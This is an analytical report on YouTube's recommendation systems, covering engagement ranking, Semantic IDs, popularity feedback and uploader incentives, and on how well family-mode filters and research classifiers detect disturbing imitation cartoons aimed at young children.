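Google now uses language models for part of this work. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, that generates candidates for both long videos and Shorts. YouTube was already using it when the paper appeared.

Older models gave each video an arbitrary ID and learned about it from the people who watched it. PLUM uses Semantic IDs, short sequences of codes computed from a video's images, sound and text. The first code places the video in a broad group, and later codes place it in narrower groups. Training also gives similar codes to videos that people often watch together, so the codes reflect audiences as well as content.

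The engineers first trained Gemini further on equal parts viewing histories and video descriptions. They then taught it to predict the codes of the next video a viewer clicked on. A "handcrafted reward", which the paper does not define, determines how likely each click is to enter the training data. In a related experiment, He and colleagues selected examples by engagement and satisfaction, and the model's input covered roughly the last 100 videos a person had watched. The model generates several likely code sequences, and YouTube looks up the matching videos among billions. Other software then ranks them.

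This design recommends a much wider range of videos. The videos that made up 95% of PLUM's recommendations included 2.6 times as many different long videos as the older model's, and 13 times as many Shorts. When YouTube added PLUM's candidates to the live system, total views rose by 0.8% for long videos and 0.39% for Shorts, compared with giving the older model the same extra space for candidates. YouTube evidently still tracks views as a measure of success, which is different from ranking each video by the views it already has.

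*Better Generalization with Semantic IDs* (2023) found that Semantic IDs could also replace video IDs in a YouTube ranking model and improve its predictions for new and rarely watched videos. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Tokens are All You Need* that they made this replacement on the YouTube homepage. The main measures did not change, but click rates for fresh videos rose by between 0.59% and 1.11%.

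Semantic IDs could matter a good deal for imitation cartoons. Under the older approach, the software had little information about a new upload until people watched it. With Semantic IDs, a crude copy of Peppa Pig that looks and sounds like the original could get similar codes and be recommended to the original's audience on its first day. This is an inference from the design, and the codes might equally help YouTube recognise the copy. The papers report no tests on children's videos.

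YouTube has also adjusted its scores to favour less familiar creators. According to *Learning to Alleviate Familiarity Bias in Video Recommendation* (2026), viewers then spent a larger share of their watch time on videos that were new to them, while total watch time stayed level or rose slightly. The added variety may suit adults better than parents who have settled on two trusted channels for their child.

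### Where popularity still enters

The term "view-count ranking" accurately describes the Trending page of 2008 and roughly describes the click-driven system that ended in 2012. Since then, popularity has influenced rankings in at least three places.

Popularity shapes the training data, because popular videos supply more of the examples. Covington and colleagues found that, without a correction for timing, their candidate model would reproduce the average popularity of the previous few weeks. They added each example's age as an input, which helped new videos but did not remove the advantage of popular ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that models using video IDs work best for popular videos and have a "popularity bias", which Semantic IDs should reduce.

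The models also receive figures on how earlier viewers behaved. YouTube's information sheet lists click rate and average viewing time, which are averages rather than totals, so a video with few views can do well on both. YouTube has not made clear whether the total view count is also an input. The information sheet leaves it out, but Goodrow's post mentions "views" once in a list of useful signals. In *Product features*, a page about search, YouTube says it often uses relevance, freshness or popularity for music and entertainment, which presumably includes nursery songs and cartoons.

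Viewers can also see how many views a video has. A parent choosing between two Peppa Pig videos may well trust the one with 300 million views, and that choice becomes another training example. A child who cannot read is unlikely to be swayed by the count. None of the engineering papers measures how much the displayed count affects clicks.

### What YouTube discloses about its family modes

The engineering papers are about YouTube in general. For YouTube Kids, the public has to rely mainly on help pages, where YouTube explains where recommendations come from but says very little about how they are ordered. YouTube says on its help page about recommended videos that software selects these videos from the filtered pool "without human review".

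On another help page, the company says that videos on the home screen go through extra human review. Recommendations can appear there too, so the two statements seem to conflict. Staff probably review the sections they put together themselves. PPC Land's *YouTube Kids content filtering explained* (2026) lists these as series, music, learning, discovery and games, and reports that a new user gets no personal recommendations until the app has enough history. If so, human selection matters most in a child's first sessions, and software chooses more of the videos as the child keeps watching.

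YouTube explains search in slightly more detail. According to *Product features*, the children's app generally ranks search results "similarly" to the main site, with additional factors for quality and safety. The main site considers how well a video matches the search terms, how long other people watched it after the same search, and how trustworthy the channel seems. YouTube does not say how much weight the app gives the additional factors.

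YouTube sets out its quality principles for children's videos in *Best practices for kids & family content*. Its examples of low quality include familiar characters in inappropriate situations and titles stuffed with keywords, a description that fits much of Elsagate.

The company offers one figure as evidence that the principles work. In *Enabling a high quality kids experience & helping kids creators thrive*, it reports that viewing of high-quality content in YouTube Kids has risen by more than 45% since it began using them in recommendations. But it does not give the starting level or say whether it measured this viewing as a share of all viewing. If total viewing in the app had grown by 45% over the same period, high-quality content's share might not have changed.

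YouTube describes which videos each level of supervised account allows, but not how it ranks them. These accounts run on the main site, so the quality principles presumably apply. YouTube has not disclosed whether it trains separate ranking models for children, whether any such models optimize for watch time, or whether PLUM supplies their candidate videos.

### How far to trust the documents

The papers are good evidence of what YouTube's engineers were trying to achieve, because the engineers wrote for other specialists and admitted some unflattering things, such as the feedback loop. But the papers omit the weights, the reward and the full list of inputs, so nobody can work out from them what YouTube would recommend to a particular child.

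The results are also averages over very many viewers. Suppose young children account for 2% of viewing, and a change makes recommendations 10% worse for them and 1% better for everyone else. The average still improves by almost 0.8%, and YouTube would probably count the test as a success. Surveys would be unlikely to reveal the problem, since the children affected rarely answer them.

Goodrow's post needs more caution than the papers because it was meant to reassure the public. It gives no error rates for the classifiers of 2011 and 2016, so its announcement of them is not evidence of how well they work. The Elsagate videos were still drawing large audiences in 2017, after both classifiers were in place. These cases do not prove that the classifiers failed, because viewers may have reached some of the videos through search or subscriptions.

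Descriptions of the software also go out of date. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* points out that platforms change their algorithms frequently and that outside researchers lack the data to audit them. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that outsiders have no access to the software that retrieves candidate videos or to the models that rank them. A parent therefore cannot learn from a paper, even an accurate one, which version of the system chose a particular video.

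## Why ranking by engagement can favour unsuitable videos

Critics argue that ranking by engagement can favour frightening or violent videos, even though none of the ranking formulas that YouTube has published contains a term that rewards them. Their argument has six steps, covering what engagement measures, how small children behave, autoplay, similarity between videos, popularity, and how uploaders respond. The evidence for some of these steps is much better than for others.

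### Attention and benefit

A platform that treats engagement as a sign of benefit assumes that people choose what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, question that assumption with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest may be hoping that the host will take it away.

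Their model splits the viewer into two decision-makers. An impulsive self moves on to the next video automatically whenever the current one appeals to it. A deliberate self decides whether to stay only when the impulsive one loses interest. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the viewer's real ones, and use four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of a video to the deliberate self;
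- *W* is the value of what the viewer could otherwise do in that time;
- *q* is the chance, after each video, that the deliberate self still wants more;
- *p* is the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

For anyone who uses the platform at all, the averages are

videos per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the videos the deliberate self wanted. The second covers the extra ones, which lengthen the session but reduce the benefit. The invented figures below use v = 2 and W = 1.

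| | q | p | Videos per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Videos that stay worthwhile for longer | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish videos | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the session from five videos to nine, so a platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart. If *p* rises above 5/6, the net benefit becomes negative and the viewer stops visiting. Engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to an addict going "cold turkey".

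One limit on ranking by engagement is that viewers may stay away if they expect to waste an afternoon. A four-year-old probably can't make that judgement, and a parent who might make it for the child sees only part of the session.

The model does not show that unsuitable videos are the most moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement serves viewers nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. By "benefit" they mean what viewers would want on reflection, but a child might still want the violent cartoon after reflecting. They thank Cristos Goodrow, the YouTube vice president, for feedback, so at least one senior person at the company knew of the argument by 2022.

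Two studies support the general point, although neither concerns small children or unsuitable videos. *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation* (2026) compared 13 recommender systems and found that those with stronger engagement did not recommend videos with more depth. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that ranking by what young American adults say they value could usefully complement ranking by engagement.

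### Why the gap may be wider for small children

Adults can correct the software by disliking a video or answering a survey. Small children rarely do either, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, reports that 65% of 8- to 17-year-olds on social media mainly read, watch, follow or like, while 34% share, comment or post. These figures can't establish what small children do, because they cover older children and count those who press "like" in the larger group. But a child who cannot read is unlikely to know what a dislike button does, so the software has to rely on clicks and viewing time.

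Many children also watch through an adult's account. The Australian regulator eSafety found that 54% of the 8- to 12-year-olds who had used social media did so through a parent's or carer's account, according to a release carried by Medianet (2025). YouTube was the most popular service in that age group. The figure covers all the services together and excludes preschoolers, who presumably depend on a parent's account even more. If YouTube predicts how satisfied the account holder will be with a cartoon, its prediction may be for the adult rather than the child who is watching.

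The evidence that children keep watching what frightens them is much weaker. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* cites research that children are attracted to fast-paced violence with appealing characters such as superheroes. But *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?*, a review of research on horror, describes an early study of 43 children aged seven and eight in which only about 40% liked scary programmes and 68% said they avoided them on television. *Multicomponent approach reveals differences in affective responses among children and adolescents* found that children aged 8 to 11 looked at the screen less than adults did, particularly during frightening clips.

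However, the video keeps playing when a child looks away, so a child hiding behind a cushion adds as much watch time as one who is enthralled. Ranking by engagement can therefore favour frightening videos even if fear doesn't attract children, as long as some frightened children leave the video running. A child who swipes the video away after five seconds sends the opposite signal, and the studies above did not test how often preschoolers do that.

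### When doing nothing counts as watching

Autoplay makes it easier to leave a video running. Without it, the child has to pick the next video, which interrupts the impulsive self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Autoplay removes this interruption, which the model represents as an increase in *p*. The suggested thumbnails also stay on the screen and can tempt a child whose attention has started to drift.

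Autoplay makes it harder for the software to detect videos that children dislike, because a video plays to the end even if the child has left the room. This does not directly favour unsuitable videos, since it happens with a counting song as well as a violent imitation.

Suppose two videos each last ten minutes, and children who are paying attention stop watching the upsetting one after two minutes and the pleasant one after eight. If half of all plays run unattended to the end, the average watch time is six minutes for the upsetting video and nine for the pleasant one. Attentive children watch the pleasant video four times as long, but its average is only one and a half times as long. YouTube could correct for this by discounting minutes played after a video starts automatically, but it has not disclosed in its papers on ranking whether it does.

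### How imitations end up beside the originals

The software must select an imitation as a candidate before it can rank it. It selects candidates partly by shared audiences and by features of the images, sound and text. According to *SafeScreen* (2026), recommenders built on such signals mainly optimise engagement and do not enforce safety limits for individual viewers.

Imitators of Peppa Pig can easily copy its title, tags, colours and theme tune. A parent cares whether the dentist comforts Peppa or pulls out her teeth, but that difference may appear in only a few seconds of footage.

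Shared audiences should be a better guide. Adults who enjoy gory parodies mostly watch different things from families with toddlers, so the software can learn to keep the two kinds of video apart. This works less well when viewers cannot tell the difference. If a three-year-old taps on a real Peppa Pig video and then on an imitation, the viewing record links the two, and the software becomes more likely to suggest the imitation to the next child.

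This step is plausible given how the software works, but similarity only puts an imitation among the candidates. It still has to rank above the original or the other candidates.

### A ranking example with invented numbers

Suppose YouTube has one recommendation slot to fill and is choosing between a genuine episode of a cartoon and a disturbing imitation with a more startling thumbnail. The figures in this example are invented.

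| | Genuine episode | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 4% | 10% |
| Minutes watched after a click | 6 | 3 |
| Expected minutes per showing | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The imitation ranks higher on both clicks and expected watch time, even though each viewer watches it for only half as long. It would have ranked lower on watch time only if each viewer had watched for less than 2.4 minutes. YouTube's switch to watch time in 2012 therefore helps against videos whose thumbnails lead to immediate disappointment, but helps less against a video that delivers several minutes of what its thumbnail promises.

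A penalty for unsuitable videos would reverse the order if it cut the imitation's score by more than 20%, since 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24. The formula that YouTube's engineers published in 2016 slightly overstates watch time when clicks are common. It would give scores of about 0.33 and 0.25, and the penalty would have to exceed 25%.

That is a modest penalty if the software knows which video is unsuitable, but usually it has only an estimate. Let *s* be the estimated probability that a video is unsuitable, and let *λ* set the strength of the penalty:

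adjusted score = expected minutes × (1 − λs)

If the software gives the imitation a 50% chance of being unsuitable and the genuine episode a 0% chance, *λ* has to exceed 0.4. But the genuine episode may also have a dentist and a crying pig. If the software gives it a 30% chance, *λ* has to exceed about 0.77. A penalty that strong would also push down many harmless videos that look suspicious. So the size of the penalty matters less than how well the software can tell the two videos apart.

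### Popularity that feeds on itself

Once the imitation has won a few places, its early success may bring more. The classic evidence that popularity can grow this way is an experiment reported in 2006 by Salganik, Dodds and Watts in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. The 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song.

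Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no download counts. The same song could also do well in one world and badly in another. The songs that people without the counts judged best rarely did very badly, and those they judged worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible.

The first version of the experiment showed the songs in a random order in a grid. In the second version, participants who saw the download counts got a single list with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success became even more unequal and unpredictable. The second version is more like a recommender system because popularity also determined position. For a child who cannot read a view count, position probably matters more than the count.

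A follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reversed the counts for some of its 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that such mistakes usually don't last. Suppose only 15% of people would choose the worse of two options unaided, but by chance 95% of the early choosers did. If later people go halfway between their own taste and the crowd, 55% of them choose it. Its lead then shrinks, the next group feels less pressure, and eventually the better option overtakes it. The worse option stays ahead only if its share of new choices is at least as large as its share of past ones. Van de Rijt reanalysed earlier experiments, including the music ones, and found that the better options were recovering when the trials ended. In a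 new experiment with longer sequences of choices, the better option won every time.

This is a strong objection to the idea that an early lead lasts for ever, but it is less reassuring about children's videos. Van de Rijt assumes that people can still find the less popular option, whereas a recommender system may stop showing it. He also defines the better option as the one most people would choose without seeing the counts. If most toddlers would choose the imitation that way, it would become the more popular video even if it started behind.

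Improving a recommender system can also make it favour popular titles less. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed an experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in 2025, one group kept an old version of the system while the other received every improvement. The improvements moved recommendations and viewing away from the most popular 5% of titles, mainly towards moderately popular ones. A standard index of concentration fell by 5.7% for recommendations and 1.2% for plays, while viewing hours rose by 0.37%.

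Aridor and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because a recommender favours popular titles when it has too little information about the others, and does so less as it improves. Netflix chooses its catalogue, so its subscribers do not see cartoons from anonymous uploaders. On YouTube, however, a moderately popular video may be an imitation.

*Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations led towards videos with higher engagement, more strongly in Shorts. This is consistent with a feedback loop, but also with a system that simply finds videos people like.

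### What uploaders learn

Uploaders do not need to know the ranking formula to respond to it. Their own statistics show which videos did well, and they can make more of the same.

A small advantage can then compound. Suppose 5% of new cartoons are disturbing, and each earns 1.25 times as much watch time as a harmless one, as in the invented example. If uploaders copy videos in proportion to the watch time they earn, the ratio of disturbing to harmless cartoons grows by a quarter each round. After ten rounds, about a third of new cartoons are disturbing, even if no uploader wanted to frighten anyone. This calculation illustrates a tendency rather than a forecast, because it assumes that the advantage never shrinks, that moderators do nothing and that uploaders have no scruples.

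Wei, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Auditing Engagement Incentives in the Kidfluencer Ecosystem*, looked for features linked to higher engagement in 4,208 videos from 56 YouTube channels centred on real children. They used AI models and keyword rules to score titles, thumbnails and descriptions. Videos with "emotional bait", such as a crying face in the thumbnail or an invented emergency in the title, had 65.6% more views than others on the same channel, while product placement brought no measurable gain.

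An uploader who reads those statistics has a reason to show a distressed child in the next thumbnail. But Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the extra views may reflect what audiences like, what YouTube promotes, or both. They also excluded animated channels. A video with a thumbnail of a crying child may itself be harmless.

An experiment with drawings shows that visible popularity can change what people make. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues asked 1,008 participants to choose one of up to 12 small black-and-white images, alter it and add the result to the collection. Participants tried to make an image that later participants would choose. Half of the collections showed how often people had already chosen each image.

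In those collections, participants built more on popular images, made smaller changes, more often enlarged a feature that was already there, and were less likely to turn the image into something new. This resembles Bridle's account of uploaders who pile up popular keywords and characters. But the differences were small. Participants enlarged an existing feature in 23% of edits when they could see the counts and in 20% when they could not. They also had no advertising money at stake, and such money might make real uploaders imitate more.

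### Three other explanations

Suitable videos may hold children's attention longer. The invented example would have a different result if the genuine episode held viewers for eight minutes instead of six, because its expected watch time would rise to 0.32 minutes. This is quite possible, since small children replay favourite songs and episodes many times. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) found that potentially harmful videos of teenagers on Douyin and Kwai, two Chinese platforms, received fewer likes than harmless ones. This result concerns likes rather than watch time, and teenagers rather than small children, but it contradicts any simple rule that harmful videos are more engaging.

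**Satisfaction may correct for attention.** YouTube's engineers say it also ranks videos by predicted satisfaction. Suppose 80% of viewers would rate the genuine episode highly and 50% the imitation. Multiplying the videos' scores by these figures gives 0.19 for the genuine episode and 0.15 for the imitation, so the genuine episode ranks higher.

Platforms do not have to give up watch time to satisfy people. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a seven-day test in which a short-video platform used questionnaire answers in its ranking, and both satisfaction and watch time rose. This is good evidence against critics who treat the two as opposites, but it is weaker for preschoolers. Without their answers, the software may predict the same satisfaction for both cartoons, say 70%, and the imitation would still rank higher.

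**Children may come across unsuitable videos because someone looked for them.** A search for "peppa pig dentist" can bring up a violent cartoon without any recommendation, and some older children want to see gore. In such cases, ranking would be serving existing demand. Researchers can separate that demand from the effect of recommendations if they know both what a platform showed and what people played. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) did this for Netflix. It estimated what viewers already wanted, simulated their choices under other algorithms, and concluded that the current system produced much more viewing than the alternatives. Netflix's recommendations therefore do more than serve existing demand, but the study does not show how much recommendations increase viewing of disturbing cartoons on YouTube.

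### An experiment that could separate them

YouTube could distinguish between these explanations by changing only how it ranks videos for some children. It would randomly assign volunteer families to two groups. One group would keep the usual ranking, while the other would get the same candidate videos ranked without using predicted clicks or watch time. Reviewers who did not know which group a video came from would judge its suitability, and YouTube would record whether each play began with a recommendation, autoplay or a search.

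| If this explanation is right | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Ranking by engagement favours unsuitable videos | More unsuitable recommendations under the usual ranking |
| Suitable videos hold children longer | Fewer unsuitable recommendations under the usual ranking |
| Satisfaction already corrects for attention | About the same number in both groups |
| Demand or search explains the exposure | Similar numbers of unsuitable plays in both groups, mostly from searches |

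Several explanations could be partly right, in which case the sizes of the differences would matter more than their direction. The Netflix experiment shows that a large platform can withhold changes from some users for two months, but outsiders cannot run the full test on YouTube. Audit accounts are only a partial substitute because they have no preferences, so they cannot be used to measure how much of the content real children would have searched for anyway.

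## How family modes filter, and how well automatic detection works

A family mode recommends only videos that have passed through a filter. On YouTube, the uploader first labels the video, then software checks it, and human reviewers look at some of the results. Parents can report or block what gets through. Unsuitable videos can get past all of these stages, and tests by outside researchers suggest that it is still hard for software to distinguish a disturbing cartoon from a harmless one.

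### The uploader's label

Uploaders must tell YouTube whether their videos are made for kids, either for each video or for a whole channel. According to PPC Land's *Made for kids*, a channel-level choice covers all past and future uploads unless the uploader changes the setting for a particular video. A violent parody may therefore carry the same label as the nursery rhymes on the same channel.

Makers of imitation cartoons have reasons both to use and to avoid the "made for kids" label. YouTube tells uploaders in *Determining if your content is "made for kids"* that labelled videos are more likely to be recommended beside other children's videos. However, the label also rules out targeted advertisements.

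YouTube uses machine learning to look for wrong labels and can override the uploader's choice. But YouTube's *Set your channel or video's audience* warns uploaders not to rely on this, because its systems may miss videos that regulators would consider child-directed. In 2020, YouTube told Disney that it had relabelled more than 300 of the company's videos as made for kids, and it was still correcting Disney's labels in 2022, according to PPC Land. Disney later faced a $10 million penalty from the FTC. YouTube's software has also wrongly labelled videos as made for kids even though their creators had marked them as unsuitable for children.

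Even a correct label indicates only who a video is for, not whether it is suitable.

### Automatic checks

YouTube Kids takes its videos from the main site, where YouTube's ordinary moderation has already removed some. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) reports that YouTube removed nearly 9.5 million videos in the last three months of 2024, and TikTok over 153 million. These totals cover all policy violations, whoever the audience was, and do not show how many videos the platforms missed.

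The children's app then applies its own filters to the title, the thumbnail and the video itself. A problem in any of the three blocks the video, according to PPC Land's summary of a Q&A that YouTube published in April 2026. YouTube gave no error rates.

An imitator can easily choose a harmless title and thumbnail, so only the video itself can reveal the deception. The violent scene may last a few seconds, or the images may be harmless and the sound unsuitable, which a filter that examines only images cannot detect. In *Enhanced Multimodal Content Moderation of Children's Videos using Audiovisual Fusion*, Ahmed, Khan and Sukthankar (2024) describe two videos they found while sampling preschool material on YouTube Kids. In one, a furious cartoon character shoots at others with a machine gun. If the video was available in the Preschool setting, which excludes violent animation, the filter had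 failed. The researchers do not say how many videos they looked through, so these examples do not show how often the filter fails.

Ahmed and colleagues' other example is a video with fast, loud piano music and garish colours that suggests hitting the piano with a bat. They regard such videos as harmful to small children. YouTube's rules for the app do not mention loud music or rapid movement, so a filter that enforces the rules would be unlikely to block the video on those grounds.

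Rules written for whole age groups also cannot account for individual children. YouTube allows age-appropriate videos about loss and grief even under the Preschool setting. Such a video may suit most four-year-olds but upset one whose dog has just died. *SafeScreen* makes the same criticism of platform moderation in general.

A filter trained on older examples may also fail to recognise new kinds of unsuitable video. YouTube says it updates the app's filters promptly when an unsuitable trend appears on the main site, but PPC Land points out that the company does not say how quickly. *VLM as Policy* (2025) found that rule changes were too slow to keep up with trends on short-video platforms. It introduced KuaiMod, a system that uses an AI model and user reports to revise its moderation policy more often. KuaiMod outperformed the other methods on the paper's own benchmark.

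### Reviewers, reports and blocks

In YouTube Kids, reviewers check only samples of the filters' decisions, and engineers adjust the software based on the mistakes the reviewers find. Sampling is a sensible way to measure errors, but it can easily miss individual inappropriate videos. If one video in 1,000 is inappropriate, a reviewer who checks 500 at random has about a 61% chance of finding none.

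Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, notes that automated moderation alone had proved insufficient and that platforms had to bring back human moderators. But checking every reported video by hand is impractical on a site of YouTube's size.

When a parent reports a video and reviewers agree it is unsuitable, YouTube removes it from the children's app for everyone. Blocking a video or channel hides it only from one child's profile, so other families, and even a brother or sister with a separate profile, can still see it.

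Both tools require a parent to notice the video. In interviews for *YouthCare* (2025), a study of a tool for parents and teenagers, parents said that checking videos was time-consuming and laborious, and that the available filters did not fully meet their needs. Parents of preschoolers may find it even harder to spot unsuitable videos, because a three-year-old cannot always explain what was frightening.

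### A test set of 4,797 videos

YouTube's filters are not open to outside testing, so researchers have built their own. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) made the best-known early attempt in *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*. They used search terms and channel names from a Reddit forum about Elsagate to find videos, then added ordinary cartoons, popular videos and a random selection. They sorted 4,797 of these videos into four classes, defining a toddler as a child aged one to five.

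| Class | Meaning | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Appropriate for toddlers and of interest to them | 1,513 |
| Disturbing | Aimed at toddlers but inappropriate for them | 929 |
| Restricted | Not aimed at toddlers, and inappropriate for anyone under 17 | 419 |
| Irrelevant | Acceptable, but of little interest to toddlers, such as *Minecraft* videos | 1,936 |

The strict definition of "disturbing" covered anything aimed at toddlers that would receive an American film rating of PG or higher. *Frozen* is rated PG, so the class may include some videos that many parents would accept.

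Two of the researchers and one of 76 students labelled each video. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.60. Kappa is zero when people agree only as often as chance would produce and one when they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With classes of these sizes, chance agreement is about 31%, so a kappa of 0.60 means that any two people gave the same label roughly 72% of the time. The two researchers agreed somewhat more often, with a kappa of 0.69. The team dropped the 4% of videos for which all three labels differed. If people disagree this often, no software can match all of their labels.

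The team next looked for signs that might identify the disturbing videos without anyone watching them. In the set collected through the Elsagate forum, 78.6% of the videos with "peppa" in the title were disturbing. This does not mean that most Peppa Pig videos on YouTube were disturbing, because the researchers had searched for terms that people associated with disturbing videos. The same words also appeared in the titles of suitable videos, and the two classes shared many tags.

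Thumbnails could make a suitable video look unsuitable, or the reverse. Among the ordinary cartoons, every video whose thumbnail Google's image software rated as violent was suitable, and those the researchers inspected showed mild slapstick such as Tom hitting Jerry. Categories were no more reliable, as uploaders had filed 21 of the disturbing Elsagate-related videos under Education. Papadamou and colleagues concluded that no metadata clearly separated the classes, and that a parent might have to watch the video itself to judge it.

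### Likes, views and removals

Disturbing videos had a higher share of likes than suitable ones. The researchers took this as a sign that uploaders were manipulating the figures to improve the videos' ranking. They did not test this, and teenagers or adults who enjoyed the parodies could also have produced the same pattern.

In the Elsagate-related set, suitable videos had substantially more views than disturbing ones. Ranking by view count would have favoured the suitable videos, which is evidence against the simple claim that YouTube served disturbing videos because they had the most views. The pattern did not hold in the other sets, but those together contained only 72 disturbing videos. YouTube had also removed a large number of videos in November 2017, a year before the team collected part of its sample. If popular disturbing videos were more likely to be reported and removed, the remaining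 ones would have fewer views on average than disturbing videos had before the removals.

By 10 May 2019, 20.5% of the disturbing videos were offline and YouTube had age-restricted 6.9% of the rest, leaving about 74% of the total available without a restriction. The disturbing videos were on average 942 days old, so YouTube had generally had time to examine them.

The 20.5% includes videos that uploaders deleted themselves. Since 9.65% of the suitable videos had also disappeared, YouTube's action against disturbing content may account for only about half of the removals. The sample also could not include anything YouTube had removed before the researchers collected it, so the figure shows that YouTube was slow to deal with the videos that had survived its earlier removals, not that it had caught only a fifth of all disturbing videos ever uploaded.

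### What the 2019 classifier could do

Papadamou and colleagues also trained a classifier, software that assigns each video to one of the four classes. It used the title, tags, thumbnail, viewing statistics and details such as the video's length, but not the footage or the sound. It was right for 64% of the videos, compared with 40% for guessing "irrelevant" every time. A version that used only the thumbnail was right for 63.6%, so the other inputs added little.

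The researchers then merged the classes into two, "inappropriate" for disturbing and restricted videos and "appropriate" for the rest. Accuracy rose to 84.3%, but calling every video appropriate would have scored 72%. The "appropriate" class also included videos that were unsuitable for toddlers but not aimed at them.

For a filter, accuracy matters less than recall (the share of inappropriate videos it catches) and the false-alarm rate (the share of appropriate videos it blocks). The paper gives a recall of 89% and a precision (the share of flagged videos that are inappropriate) of 82.1%. These figures are consistent with the accuracy only if they are averages over the two classes. In that case, the classifier caught nearly all the inappropriate videos but also flagged about 22% of the appropriate ones.

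When the team ran the classifier on 233,337 Elsagate-related videos, it flagged only 1.05%. At the 22% false-alarm rate measured in testing, it would have flagged more than a fifth. The researchers do not explain the difference. The test scores are therefore a poor guide to how the classifier behaved outside the test, including in the simulated viewing sessions where the team later used it.

A follow-up, *YouTubers Not madeForKids* (2022), tried to detect channels that shared disturbing videos. This could help with new uploads, because a channel's record is available before anyone has watched its latest video. It helps less against uploaders who keep opening new channels.

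### Adding words, pictures and sound

Later systems used more of the video. Samba, a classifier from 2022, combined metadata with subtitles, so it could detect an unsuitable conversation in a video with a harmless title. But subtitles contain no music or sound effects, and Ahmed, Khan and Sukthankar point out that Samba may therefore classify a video with harmful audio as safe. Subtitles also help little with videos that have no dialogue, such as those of Webs & Tiaras.

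Other researchers have tried vision-language models, which learn to connect images with text. Ahmed, Hu and Sukthankar (2023), in *The Potential of Vision-Language Models for Content Moderation of Children's Videos*, tested versions of CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. They gave it descriptions of "malicious" and "benign" videos, and it selected whichever matched the frames better. Their test set had 1,875 ten-second cartoon clips. "Malicious" covered violence and indecency as well as frightening characters, fast repetitive movement and loud noise.

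Without further training, the basic CLIP model was right 62% of the time with the standard wording "a photo of a …". Adding words such as "cartoon" and "comic" raised this to as much as 68.5%, probably because CLIP had learned mainly from natural images. With training on labelled cartoons, the best version reached 80.3%, against 77.9% for the best earlier method. The researchers suggest that the task is difficult partly because people find it hard to put into words what makes a video inappropriate.

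The 2024 study added sound and reached 81.5% accuracy. Versions with fewer inputs or fewer trainable parts scored between 76.7% and 78.4%. The gain is useful but less impressive than it looks, because 73% of the videos in the dataset were benign, so a filter that passed every video would have been about 73% accurate.

The researchers wanted to catch harmful sound over harmless pictures, but they built the dataset from videos in which both were malicious or both were benign. The results therefore show that sound provides extra evidence when the pictures are already suspicious, but not that the system can catch a video in which only the sound is unsuitable.

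General-purpose AI models have done badly on subtle cases. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) tested whether models could identify and describe hidden or subtle unsafe content in 50 YouTube videos, with another AI model grading the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on 8% of the videos and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 10%, while the best open model, Oryx-34B, succeeded on 52%. The researchers chose the videos for being difficult, and the videos were not specifically for children. All of them were unsafe, so the test did not measure how often the models would wrongly flag harmless videos.

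### A benchmark for AI-generated children's videos

*Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a test for AI-generated videos. The researchers collected 605 of these videos with child-related tags from TikTok, YouTube and the Chinese platform RedNote. Three experts in child education then marked the risks that each video might pose to a preschooler, using 26 labels in six categories.

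The labels cover much more than violence and sex. Two of the most common were "Distorted Biological Appearance", such as an animal with two heads, and "Body Cognition Error", which covers mistakes about how bodies work. Others include dangerous behaviour that a child might copy, missing safety warnings, confusing logic and elements of horror. A platform's rules probably don't mention many of these.

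The researchers scored each model with micro-F1, which combines precision and recall across all the labels:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A score of one means that the model found every risk and invented none.

| Model | 26 labels | 6 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The researchers' system, built on Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 0.39 | 0.59 |
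| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B alone | 0.24 | 0.42 |

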